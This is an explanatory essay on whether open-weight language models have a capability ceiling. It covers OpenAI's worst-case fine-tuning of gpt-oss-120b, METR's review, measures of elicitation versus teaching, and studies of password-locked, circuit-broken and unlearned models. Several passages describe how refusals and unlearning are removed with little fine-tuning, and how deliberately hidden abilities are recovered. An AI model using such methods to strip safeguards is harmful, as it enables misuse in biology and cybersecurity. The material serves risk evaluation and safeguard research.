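Estimating a model's trained ceiling requires training it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. The model card relies on their results for its finding that even worst-case versions stay below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.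 The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from that threshold and some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

The study assumes that the model card's skilled, well-equipped adversary has a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but not the expertise and computing to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions conflict at the top of the budget range. At the rental price assumed earlier, one million dollars would pay for about a quarter of the original training run, but a little over four million would pay for all of it. An adversary with nine million dollars would be short of expertise and data rather than computing. The study also treats the budget as an assumption about attackers, and OpenAI lists estimating the cost of such fine-tuning as follow-up work.

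The researchers first put the model through a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0 per cent, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers then trained separate versions to specialise in biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to answer expert-written and public biology questions, use a web browser more effectively, and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which was its weakest skill in early experiments. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it a terminal and a browser but blocked websites that contained solutions.

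### Biology: a large rise, mostly from two sources

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The expert marks in the table come from the study and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Expert mark | Worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Free-response questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above it; the published model scored 0 because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for the 80th percentile expert | Between the two |
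| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below it |
| TroubleshootingBench, on procedures that are not available online | 36.4% for the 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | Below it |

The researchers mainly compared the worst-case gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The worst-case gpt-oss beat it by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the worst-case model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much its release would add to what was already available. That comparison supports a claim about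 marginal capability, which is separate from the ceiling.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing. They don't give a percentage for either, but the tests suggest where each mattered. Only the free-response questions drew many refusals, so the jump from 0 there is little evidence of what the model learned. The other three tests use harmless questions that the published model was already willing to answer, so any improvement on them must come from browsing, the biology training or chance. OpenAI had already taught the published model to use a browser, so people can get part of that improvement without paying for any training.

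Comparing a copy that had only its refusals removed with the full biology version isolates the effect of the domain training. An outside reviewer pressed OpenAI to separate the two, and the published study shows results for both. Without that separation, a developer could easily mistake the change in ceiling from removing refusals for evidence of how much training can raise a model's capabilities.

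The conclusion that gpt-oss is below High depends heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's method. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) notes that o3 already exceeded the expert marks on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA, so METR asked for more checks on that test. OpenAI fixed problems in the test, added training data aimed at the same skill, and introduced TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scores below the experts. If troubleshooting errors in text turned out not to be a real obstacle for someone making a weapon, much of the case for the ceiling would fail.

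### Cybersecurity: almost no rise

The cybersecurity version did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. The model card puts this version 3 percentage points behind o3. OpenAI also ran the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to combine several steps, such as finding a stolen password and using it to reach another machine. Four of the five were designed to be easy. Both the study and the model card report that every model scored 0 per cent without hints. The study implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports no successes even then.

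Refusals and browsing explain why the training helped so much less than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals didn't change its ceiling. Browsing didn't help much either. Even after training with a browser, 74 per cent of the time the model didn't try to use it, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time.

In the remaining failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. These problems had little to do with knowledge of hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, and training on 264 more puzzles did little to improve that general skill.

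An attacker can also simply try again. In the main tests, a challenge counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^(k^α),

where s is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With invented values, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would need seven independent attempts to solve 75 per cent of challenges, but about 440 attempts if α were 0.3.

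For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reaches 75 per cent on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. The researchers call this estimate naive, and it extends the curve well beyond the 16 runs per challenge described in the model card. They think that so many attempts would deter someone who has to stay hidden on a live system, but would be much less of a problem for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers. A ceiling measured with 12 attempts therefore doesn't hold for an attacker who can make hundreds, even if the weights are unchanged.

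### What a failed attempt can establish

A single version of a model that exceeds the limit refutes either a robust propensity claim or a capability ceiling. Such versions are easy to find for refusals. The claim that gpt-oss can't reach High has no known counterexample, but one could still exist.

Let T be the set of versions that the developer actually made, and let m be the best score among them. Since T is only a part of R(B),

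m ≤ C(B).

Testing therefore gives a lower bound on the trained ceiling, while a safety claim needs an upper bound, C(B) ≤ K. The developer has to argue that no other version within budget beats the best measured score, m, by more than K − m. If the highest-scoring worst-case version scores 45 and danger starts at 54, the developer has to argue that nobody with budget B could improve on that score by more than 9 points. The experiment establishes only the 45, so this argument depends on a judgement about how good the search was.

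How much a failed search should reassure people depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Let π be the probability, before any testing, that R(B) contains a dangerous version, and let q be the probability that the developer's search would find one if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a dangerous version exists is

π(1 − q) / (1 − πq).

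If π is 30 per cent and q is 80 per cent, a failed search brings the probability down to 8 per cent. If q is only 30 per cent, it falls only to 23 per cent, so the developer has learned little. Repeating the search doesn't help much if every attempt uses the same data and method, because the attempts will tend to miss the same things.

There are good reasons to think q was fairly high for gpt-oss. OpenAI used its best internal reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. In cybersecurity, it also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, among other approaches, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer brought no improvement. Several methods stopping at about the same level is better evidence of a ceiling than a single failed run.

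The limits that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge pull the other way, and they don't all affect the same claim.

Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. In cybersecurity, it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The result is weak evidence of what an attacker with a large private collection of zero-days could achieve.

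The model worked with simple tools, a terminal or a browser, and had no software to split a long task among several copies and track progress. This matters most for cybersecurity, where such software might reduce failures like poor time management and giving up early. Reviewers recommended that OpenAI apply best-of-several sampling to all its evaluations, but the company did so only in part, saying it expected limited gains.

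The researchers did no further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original data, and the researchers accept that restoring it might raise the ceiling further. They have some evidence that this would not bring quick gains, because o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same reduction in biology data, did about as well once they had removed its refusals.

Finally, OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models. This makes its marginal claim more cautious, because those models would presumably have scored higher with the same treatment. It does not affect the ceiling of gpt-oss.

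METR also notes that OpenAI's reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A real attacker has no such deadline. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights for others to build on. The start-up would not intend harm, but its budget is the relevant one for B if anyone can download the result.

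METR's remaining concern is about K. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the worst-case model's scores but not how far they were from the thresholds. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thinks it at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its review before publication, which led to one deletion but, according to METR, did not change the conclusions.

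A successful attempt to elicit a capability is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because it shows that the capability is present regardless of how thorough the search was. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2, an open model for biological sequences whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of its pretraining data. Without any fine-tuning, a simple classifier that used the model's internal states could predict how mutations affect a virus and how virulent it is about as well as a model trained without the filtering.

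### Newer open models

OpenAI's finding is about gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These are roughly seven and eight times the figures for gpt-oss-120b. Muse Spark Open may not be the strongest open model. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that it scored 76.4 on one coding test in Meta's own results, compared with 85 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, but did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools.

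The dates give a rough idea of how far the field has moved, although neither size nor coding scores measure dangerous capability. If open models still trail closed ones by the 3 to 12 months that Bengio and colleagues estimated, the leading open models of October 2026 are about level with closed models from between October 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025. General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to biology, and a company may treat a model as High out of caution. Even so, at least one of the best open models of late 2026 probably reaches that level once somebody removes its refusals. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

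A newer model therefore needs its own worst-case test, and the gpt-oss study still seems to be the most detailed one published by a developer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and gives the evidence for Meta's decision to deploy the original Muse Spark. It also describes how Meta secures the weights, so its risk conclusions apply to a model that outsiders could not modify. For the open version, Meta added safety training to suit use outside its own services, according to Arab48. That may improve the model's refusals, but it doesn't lower the trained ceiling. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the ready-made support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that came with the open version. This support is useful to legitimate developers, but it also gives everyone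 else some of the infrastructure that OpenAI assumed an adversary would have to supply.

Governments could do this testing instead. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that an American executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a process for measuring their advanced cyber capabilities. Because that process is classified, its results may inform the government's own decisions but will not be available to a hospital or foreign regulator that wants to know an open model's ceiling.

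## Why bringing out an ability costs less than teaching one

OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss-120b greatly improved the model's biology results but barely improved its hacking results. This is probably because the weights already contained much of the biology behind the refusals, but lacked the skill of managing long tasks that hacking requires. The distinction between propensities and capabilities can't explain the difference, because both sets of tests measured capability.

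Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the weights already support, through prompting, tools or light training. Teaching means training that adds knowledge or skill the weights did not contain. Capabilities and propensities can each be elicited or taught, which gives four cases. For both, elicitation usually takes much less effort.

| | The weights already support it | The weights do not support it |
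|---|---|---|
| A propensity | Complying with harmful requests: ten to a few hundred examples are enough | Pursuing a hidden aim through weeks of work: cost unknown, but it would include teaching the model to plan |
| A capability | Answering questions about weapons that the model normally refuses: 51 examples in the Safety Gap Toolkit | Carrying out long attacks on networks: almost no rise after OpenAI's 264 challenges |

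A capability ceiling can therefore hold against an attacker with a modest fine-tuning budget only if the attacker would have to teach the model a new ability. A low test score doesn't establish that, because a model can score zero whether the ability is latent or absent.

### Counting the information a model absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate the two cases by how much a model has to learn from its training examples. They call their measure excess description length, or EDL. It takes four steps:

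1. Give the model a training question and record p, the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The loss is −log₂ p, in bits. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 1 bit, and 25 per cent gives 2 bits.
2. Update the weights on that example, record the loss on the next question, and continue to the end of the data.
3. After training, measure the final model's average loss, L, on new questions of the same kind.
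4. Subtract L from each recorded loss and add up the results.

For n examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ,

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

If training goes through the data several times, only the losses from the first pass enter the sum.

This sum measures information because it is the number of bits one person would need to send the answers to another who has the same questions and an identical copy of the starting model. The sender encodes the answers one at a time, using fewer bits for answers to which the model gives a higher probability. After each answer, both people update their copies in the same way, so they finish with the same trained model. Some of the bits would be needed even with the final model, because it still can't predict every answer perfectly. EDL subtracts them, leaving the information that the model learned and can use on new questions.

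Take two invented models, each trained on 1,000 examples. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits and finish at 0.2, so both begin by giving the correct answer a 25 per cent chance and end by giving it 87 per cent. The first model's losses are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3, followed by 0.2 for the other 997 examples. It absorbs

1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5 bits.

The second model's loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.2 and averages 1.1, so it absorbs

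1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits.

The two models' answers look the same before training and after it ends. After ten training examples, however, the first model assigns the correct answer a probability of 87 per cent, while the second still assigns it about 25 per cent. Someone with ten good examples could bring out all of the first model's ability but would get almost nothing from the second.

EDL also depends on the amount of data. Stopping the same two models earlier gives these figures:

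| Training examples | First model: total bits | First model: bits per example | Second model: total bits | Second model: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 8.9 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 900 | 0.9 |

After ten examples the second model has absorbed less than the first, because it has hardly learned anything. A small total therefore indicates elicitation only if the model also improved a lot. The trend is also informative, because Donoway and colleagues expect that as the dataset grows, the information absorbed per example will fall steadily under elicitation but may rise at first under teaching.

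They explain the rise with a task made up of many separate concepts. Suppose there are 100, each example shows one at random, and the model learns a concept the first time it sees it. Early on, the model still fails most test questions, so its final loss is not much lower than the losses along the way, and EDL is small. The information per example peaks at about 179 examples, then falls as more examples repeat what the model has already learned. Seeing all 100 concepts takes about 519 examples on average.

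Elicitation can need so little data because training only has to identify which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can settle which kind of reply is wanted. Even a yes-or-no answer can carry several bits. If a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules and only one of them predicts "yes", it assigns "yes" a probability of one in eight. A "yes" then carries 3 bits and rules out the other seven rules.

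Researchers can check the method by training a model on random answers. EDL should be about zero however long the training lasts, because memorising random answers doesn't help with new questions. Answer formats are harder to handle, because a model usually learns the required format quickly and the sudden improvement can look like elicitation of the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer. Testers of dangerous abilities would need to be just as careful with refusals, because a model that learns to stop opening with "I cannot" will probably show a sharp early fall in loss whether or not it can produce the rest of the answer.

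### Experiments with bits and parameters

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to real models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

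Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and a model called TinyStories (1 billion). The predicted trends appeared across these models and tasks, and randomly shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. A task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The task was the same in both cases, so the change came from the model's earlier training and not from the task's difficulty, as the thesis predicts.

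The thresholds are the most bits per trainable parameter that a small adapter such as LoRA can absorb before it does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. They were about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. If these limits applied to the two invented models, the first would need between 25 and 250 trainable parameters to absorb its 2.5 bits, and the second would need at most about 900 to absorb its 900. The 360-fold difference in bits would become at most a 36-fold difference in parameters, because each parameter carries less under elicitation.

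Another way to measure elicitation is to count the parameters directly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and leaving the rest of the model alone. The researchers then calculated how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning this recovered:

share of the gap recovered = (s_k − s₀) / (s_full − s₀),

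where s₀ is the pretrained model's score, s_k its score after training k parameters, and s_full its score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20 to 80, the smaller number could take it as far as 50 and the larger number to 77. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the relationship across several kinds of task and families of model, including reasoning models.

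At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. A new skill seems unlikely to fit into so little space, at positions picked at random, so the training more likely redirects the model towards something it can already do. The experiment gives only upper bounds on how many parameters are needed, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen more carefully.

Researchers can also leave out the correct answers. The post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes fine-tuning a model on its own predictions after making them consistent with one another. This worked almost as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Alpaca (instructions). The labels came from the model, so they could not have supplied facts it lacked. The method didn't match training on correct labels for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.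 If a model consistently holds a false belief, it will presumably still hold that belief after this training.

### From the superficial alignment hypothesis to program length

In 2023, before these measurements, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it what format to use with people. They supported it by training a base model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples.

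Critics thought this was too sweeping. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but argues that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. It gives this as the reason Meta would not rely on that dataset alone for its Llama chat models. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on many tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning, when it should have levelled off quickly if the ability was already there. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that adjusting only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks.

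Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the disagreement to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the task complexity is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

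Such a program might add a prompt, fine-tune the model on a few compressed examples, or attach an adapter. Its length includes the code and any data or extra weights, but not standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs of each kind and kept the shortest they found for each score. The lengths they report are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples scored best at middle lengths, and adapters scored best among the longest.

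The programs were short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study initially solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

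Olmo3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits. That program was about 275 times as long as the one that scored 6.2 points lower, and even the largest programs the researchers tried did not improve much on its score. Both sides of the older dispute had a point, since a short program may bring out most of an ability while the last part needs a much longer one. For a capability ceiling, it matters whether reaching the danger threshold takes a short program or a long one.

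The same method shows that pretraining gave Olmo3 7B the ability to solve the maths problems in GSM8K, and that post-training made this ability easier to bring out. With random weights, the model never scored above 1.1 per cent, whatever program the researchers gave it. After pretraining it could reach 67.6 per cent, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits, roughly 500 times shorter, was enough for strong performance, and longer programs made little difference to the score.

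Part of that reduction may come from familiarity, because the developers of both model families had included training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two more tasks to separate the effects. Even if familiarity explains much of the reduction, the reduction still matters for open-weight models, because a developer who post-trains a model to use tools or plan experiments also makes those abilities easier for everyone else to bring out.

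The upper bounds can be very loose. After pretraining, the smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to almost the same length, so the program probably contained a complete new set of weights. Yet the researchers' whole GSM8K dataset was about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training would presumably be far shorter, so 6.2 gigabytes is unlikely to be close to the true minimum.

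The restated superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need only a short program given a pretrained model, but would need a long one without it. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the original. It doesn't identify the tasks or define how short the program must be, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular dangerous task is among them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their framework could measure the risk of releasing weights by comparing the lengths of the shortest programs for an unsafe task with and without the model. If the difference is small, the release doesn't make the task much easier. This definition is useful, but they acknowledge that the length without the model is hard to estimate. The baseline also assumes an attacker has no other model, whereas a real attacker can already download other open models.

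### What a model can practically reach

The training method alone doesn't determine whether a change elicits an ability or teaches one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can also create abilities, though people often describe it as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Supervised examples can come from search or a stronger model and contain solutions the trained model would never have found, which is one way small datasets can raise reasoning scores. Reinforcement learning often only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent.

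Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving too far from where it started. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving reply y, R(y) the reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. The best the training can do is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account because the quantity being minimised has the same form as free energy in physics, which balances energy against entropy.

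Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If the reward for the correct answer is 5β higher than for the wrong one, training raises the correct answer's probability to about 13 per cent. If the difference is 10β, the probability rises to about 96 per cent. A test that allows one attempt per question would appear to show a new ability, although the original model could already solve the problem occasionally. But if an answer's original probability, p₀(y), is zero, no reward can raise it, because the formula multiplies by p₀(y).

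In practice language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu use a looser notion, accessible support. This is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes how often the model produces behaviours in this set, and creation, their term for what teaching achieves, enlarges the set. They distinguish four situations:

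- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training makes it steadier.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it.
- The behaviour is out of reach, and the model needs new information, tools or a different learning process.

A tester can often identify the second situation by sampling the original model many times. A behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Rewording the prompt can also help. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a question wrongly as first worded but correctly in at least one paraphrase. The gap between the questions models could answer in some wording and those they answered reliably was widest for models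 of middling ability. But counting any correct answer as a success includes lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently among four options would get at least one of five paraphrases right 76 per cent of the time.

Repeated sampling is much less useful for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. A reward for finishing has nothing to reinforce, because the model almost never finishes. Li and Liu argue that progress then depends on changing how the model generates its attempts, for example by rewarding individual steps, pursuing several partial solutions at once, or adding tools. This may be why gpt-oss failed on the simulated networks.

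One objection is that reinforcement learning does create abilities, particularly in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than writing a perfect demonstration. Li and Liu agree that it can contribute, but they attribute the new abilities to combining it with search, interaction or new information. For a safety claim, whether reinforcement learning creates abilities by itself matters less than the fact that people who hold the weights can combine it with all of these. Li and Liu's paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimate. Accessible support also depends on the budget, since a behaviour that is out of reach for someone with a laptop may only be rare for a company that can run a million attempts.

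### Applying the difference in cost to dangerous abilities

Most of these experiments used harmless tasks, such as arithmetic, translation and school mathematics, which a pretrained model has had ample opportunity to learn from public text. Reliable text on how to grow a dangerous virus or rescue a failed laboratory procedure is much scarcer, and some practical skills may never have been written down. Developers who filter such material out of pretraining data are trying to ensure that anyone who wants the model to have the ability must teach it. The experiments therefore support the claim that if a dangerous ability is already latent in a model, bringing it out will probably take little fine-tuning. They don't show which dangerous abilities are latent in which models.

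EDL could help a developer find out, because it requires only training records and a held-out test. Running it on OpenAI's biology data might show whether a version of gpt-oss improved at troubleshooting after a few examples or only gradually. But EDL is an average over the test, so rare skills hardly affect it. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a critical step in making a weapon, and training reduces the model's loss on that question by 5 bits. That lowers the average loss by only 0.005 bits, which a developer could easily overlook.

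The training method also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues note that a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, can slow a model's improvement and so raise its EDL. A latent ability could then look as if it had to be taught. Small updates were also sensitive to the learning rate in Xu and Zhang's earlier paper, *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*. Training randomly selected parameters matched standard methods such as LoRA, but it required a larger learning rate than expected.

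The choice of model also matters. The Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* discusses experiments in which Qwen-2.5 models often needed only about a tenth as many updated parameters as Llama-3 models to reach comparable performance. The experiments did not establish whether this difference came from the models' design, pretraining data or post-training.

We can conclude more when a model absorbs few bits than when it absorbs many. If a model improves greatly after absorbing a few bits, the ability was evidently easy to bring out. If it absorbs hundreds of bits, it may have lacked the ability, or the developer may have trained it badly, in which case an attacker with a better method might need far fewer. EDL also currently covers only supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning to make its worst-case versions of gpt-oss.

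The number of bits a model absorbs is also a poor guide to how much it costs to change the model. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares cheap, less reliable labels with expensive, accurate ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, while a mixture did better from $256. The same sum can therefore buy different amounts of improvement, depending on which labels it is spent on. Three well-chosen examples from a virologist who charges $500 each would cost $1,500, while 1,000 examples copied from public text may cost almost nothing. The first invented model would then cost more to change than the second, although it absorbs only 1/360 as much information.

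Program length does not measure the effort of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings and checked the results against known answers. Someone without the expertise to recognise a correct answer about a dangerous procedure could not do the same. But once a skilled person has found a working 545-byte program, anyone can copy it. Task complexity is therefore a better measure of how easily people can share a modification than of how hard it is to develop.

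Teaching an ability can also be cheap. Training the second invented model on 1,000 examples would take very little computing, and Nous Research's much larger retraining of a Qwen model needed about $12 of computing by the earlier estimate. A developer who shows that an ability costs 100 times more to teach than to elicit still has to show that teaching it would exceed the attacker's budget.

That cost can also fall after release. In the multiplication experiment, teaching a model one skill reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. Similarly, if the biology start-up in METR's example pays to teach the model, people who download the start-up's version might need only elicitation. The original developer's estimate would then be too high for them, because it assumed that everyone would start from the weights it released.

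## Abilities that were suppressed and abilities that were never learned

A developer who wants to ensure that attackers must first teach the model a dangerous ability has to release weights that lack it. A low test score can't show that they do. Suppose two models both score 25% on four-option questions about dangerous biology, no better than guessing. Model A's developer trained it on ordinary scientific text, then trained it to suppress what it had learned. Model B never learned the material because its developer removed the relevant text before training.

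If the tester only asks the questions, c(θ0) is the same for both models. A's score reflects what it does with knowledge it has, so it is close to a propensity claim. B lacks the knowledge, so only its score supports a capability ceiling, and only for budgets too small to supply that knowledge.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is one way to tell such models apart. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Some had learned about biological threats and then gone through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. Others had trained on data with most of the relevant documents filtered out. When both kinds were fine-tuned on unrelated general text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The general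 text can't have taught the circuit-broken models virology, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

### How suppression hides an ability

Jain and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation of why so many of a model's abilities remain after fine-tuning. They worked mostly with small models on artificial tasks, where they could tell which abilities a model had. Fine-tuning typically added a "wrapper", their term for a minimal change on top of the existing abilities that made the abilities themselves seem to have changed. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed a hidden ability revived it with little data.

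To test how easily people can recover hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would measure a low score on these password-locked models. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability, and training that unlocked one ability could also unlock others, even behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations.

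In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods of recovering such abilities. They used ordinary password-locked models and models locked with a method based on circuit breaking, which are harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-breaking models. A developer who tried only prompting could therefore mistake a hidden ability for a missing one. In both studies, researchers hid the abilities on purpose. An ability that a model fails to show for some other reason may be harder to find, especially if nobody can write good demonstrations of it.

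Unlearning methods try to delete knowledge from a trained model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a leading method called RMU, which fine-tunes the model until unwanted text produces internal states that resemble a random vector, while other text produces much the same states as before. At first, their RMU models predicted medical text far worse than models trained on data with the medical text filtered out. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on medical articles, the RMU models' errors fell steeply almost immediately, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. Anyone judging by the initial scores alone would have wrongly concluded that the RMU models had learned less medicine.

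Deeb and Roger (2024) tested more directly whether unlearning removes facts. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The answers weren't in the fine-tuning data, so they must have come from the weights. Che and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. A step is one update to the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.

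### Safeguards trained to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make suppression harder to undo by simulating an attack during training. Let θ′ be the weights that the simulated attacker ends up with. The developer then looks for weights θ that minimise

loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ′).

The loss keeps the released model safe and useful. The penalty is high if the attacked version is harmful, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and reported that TAR was the first to withstand the paper's own rigorous attacks.

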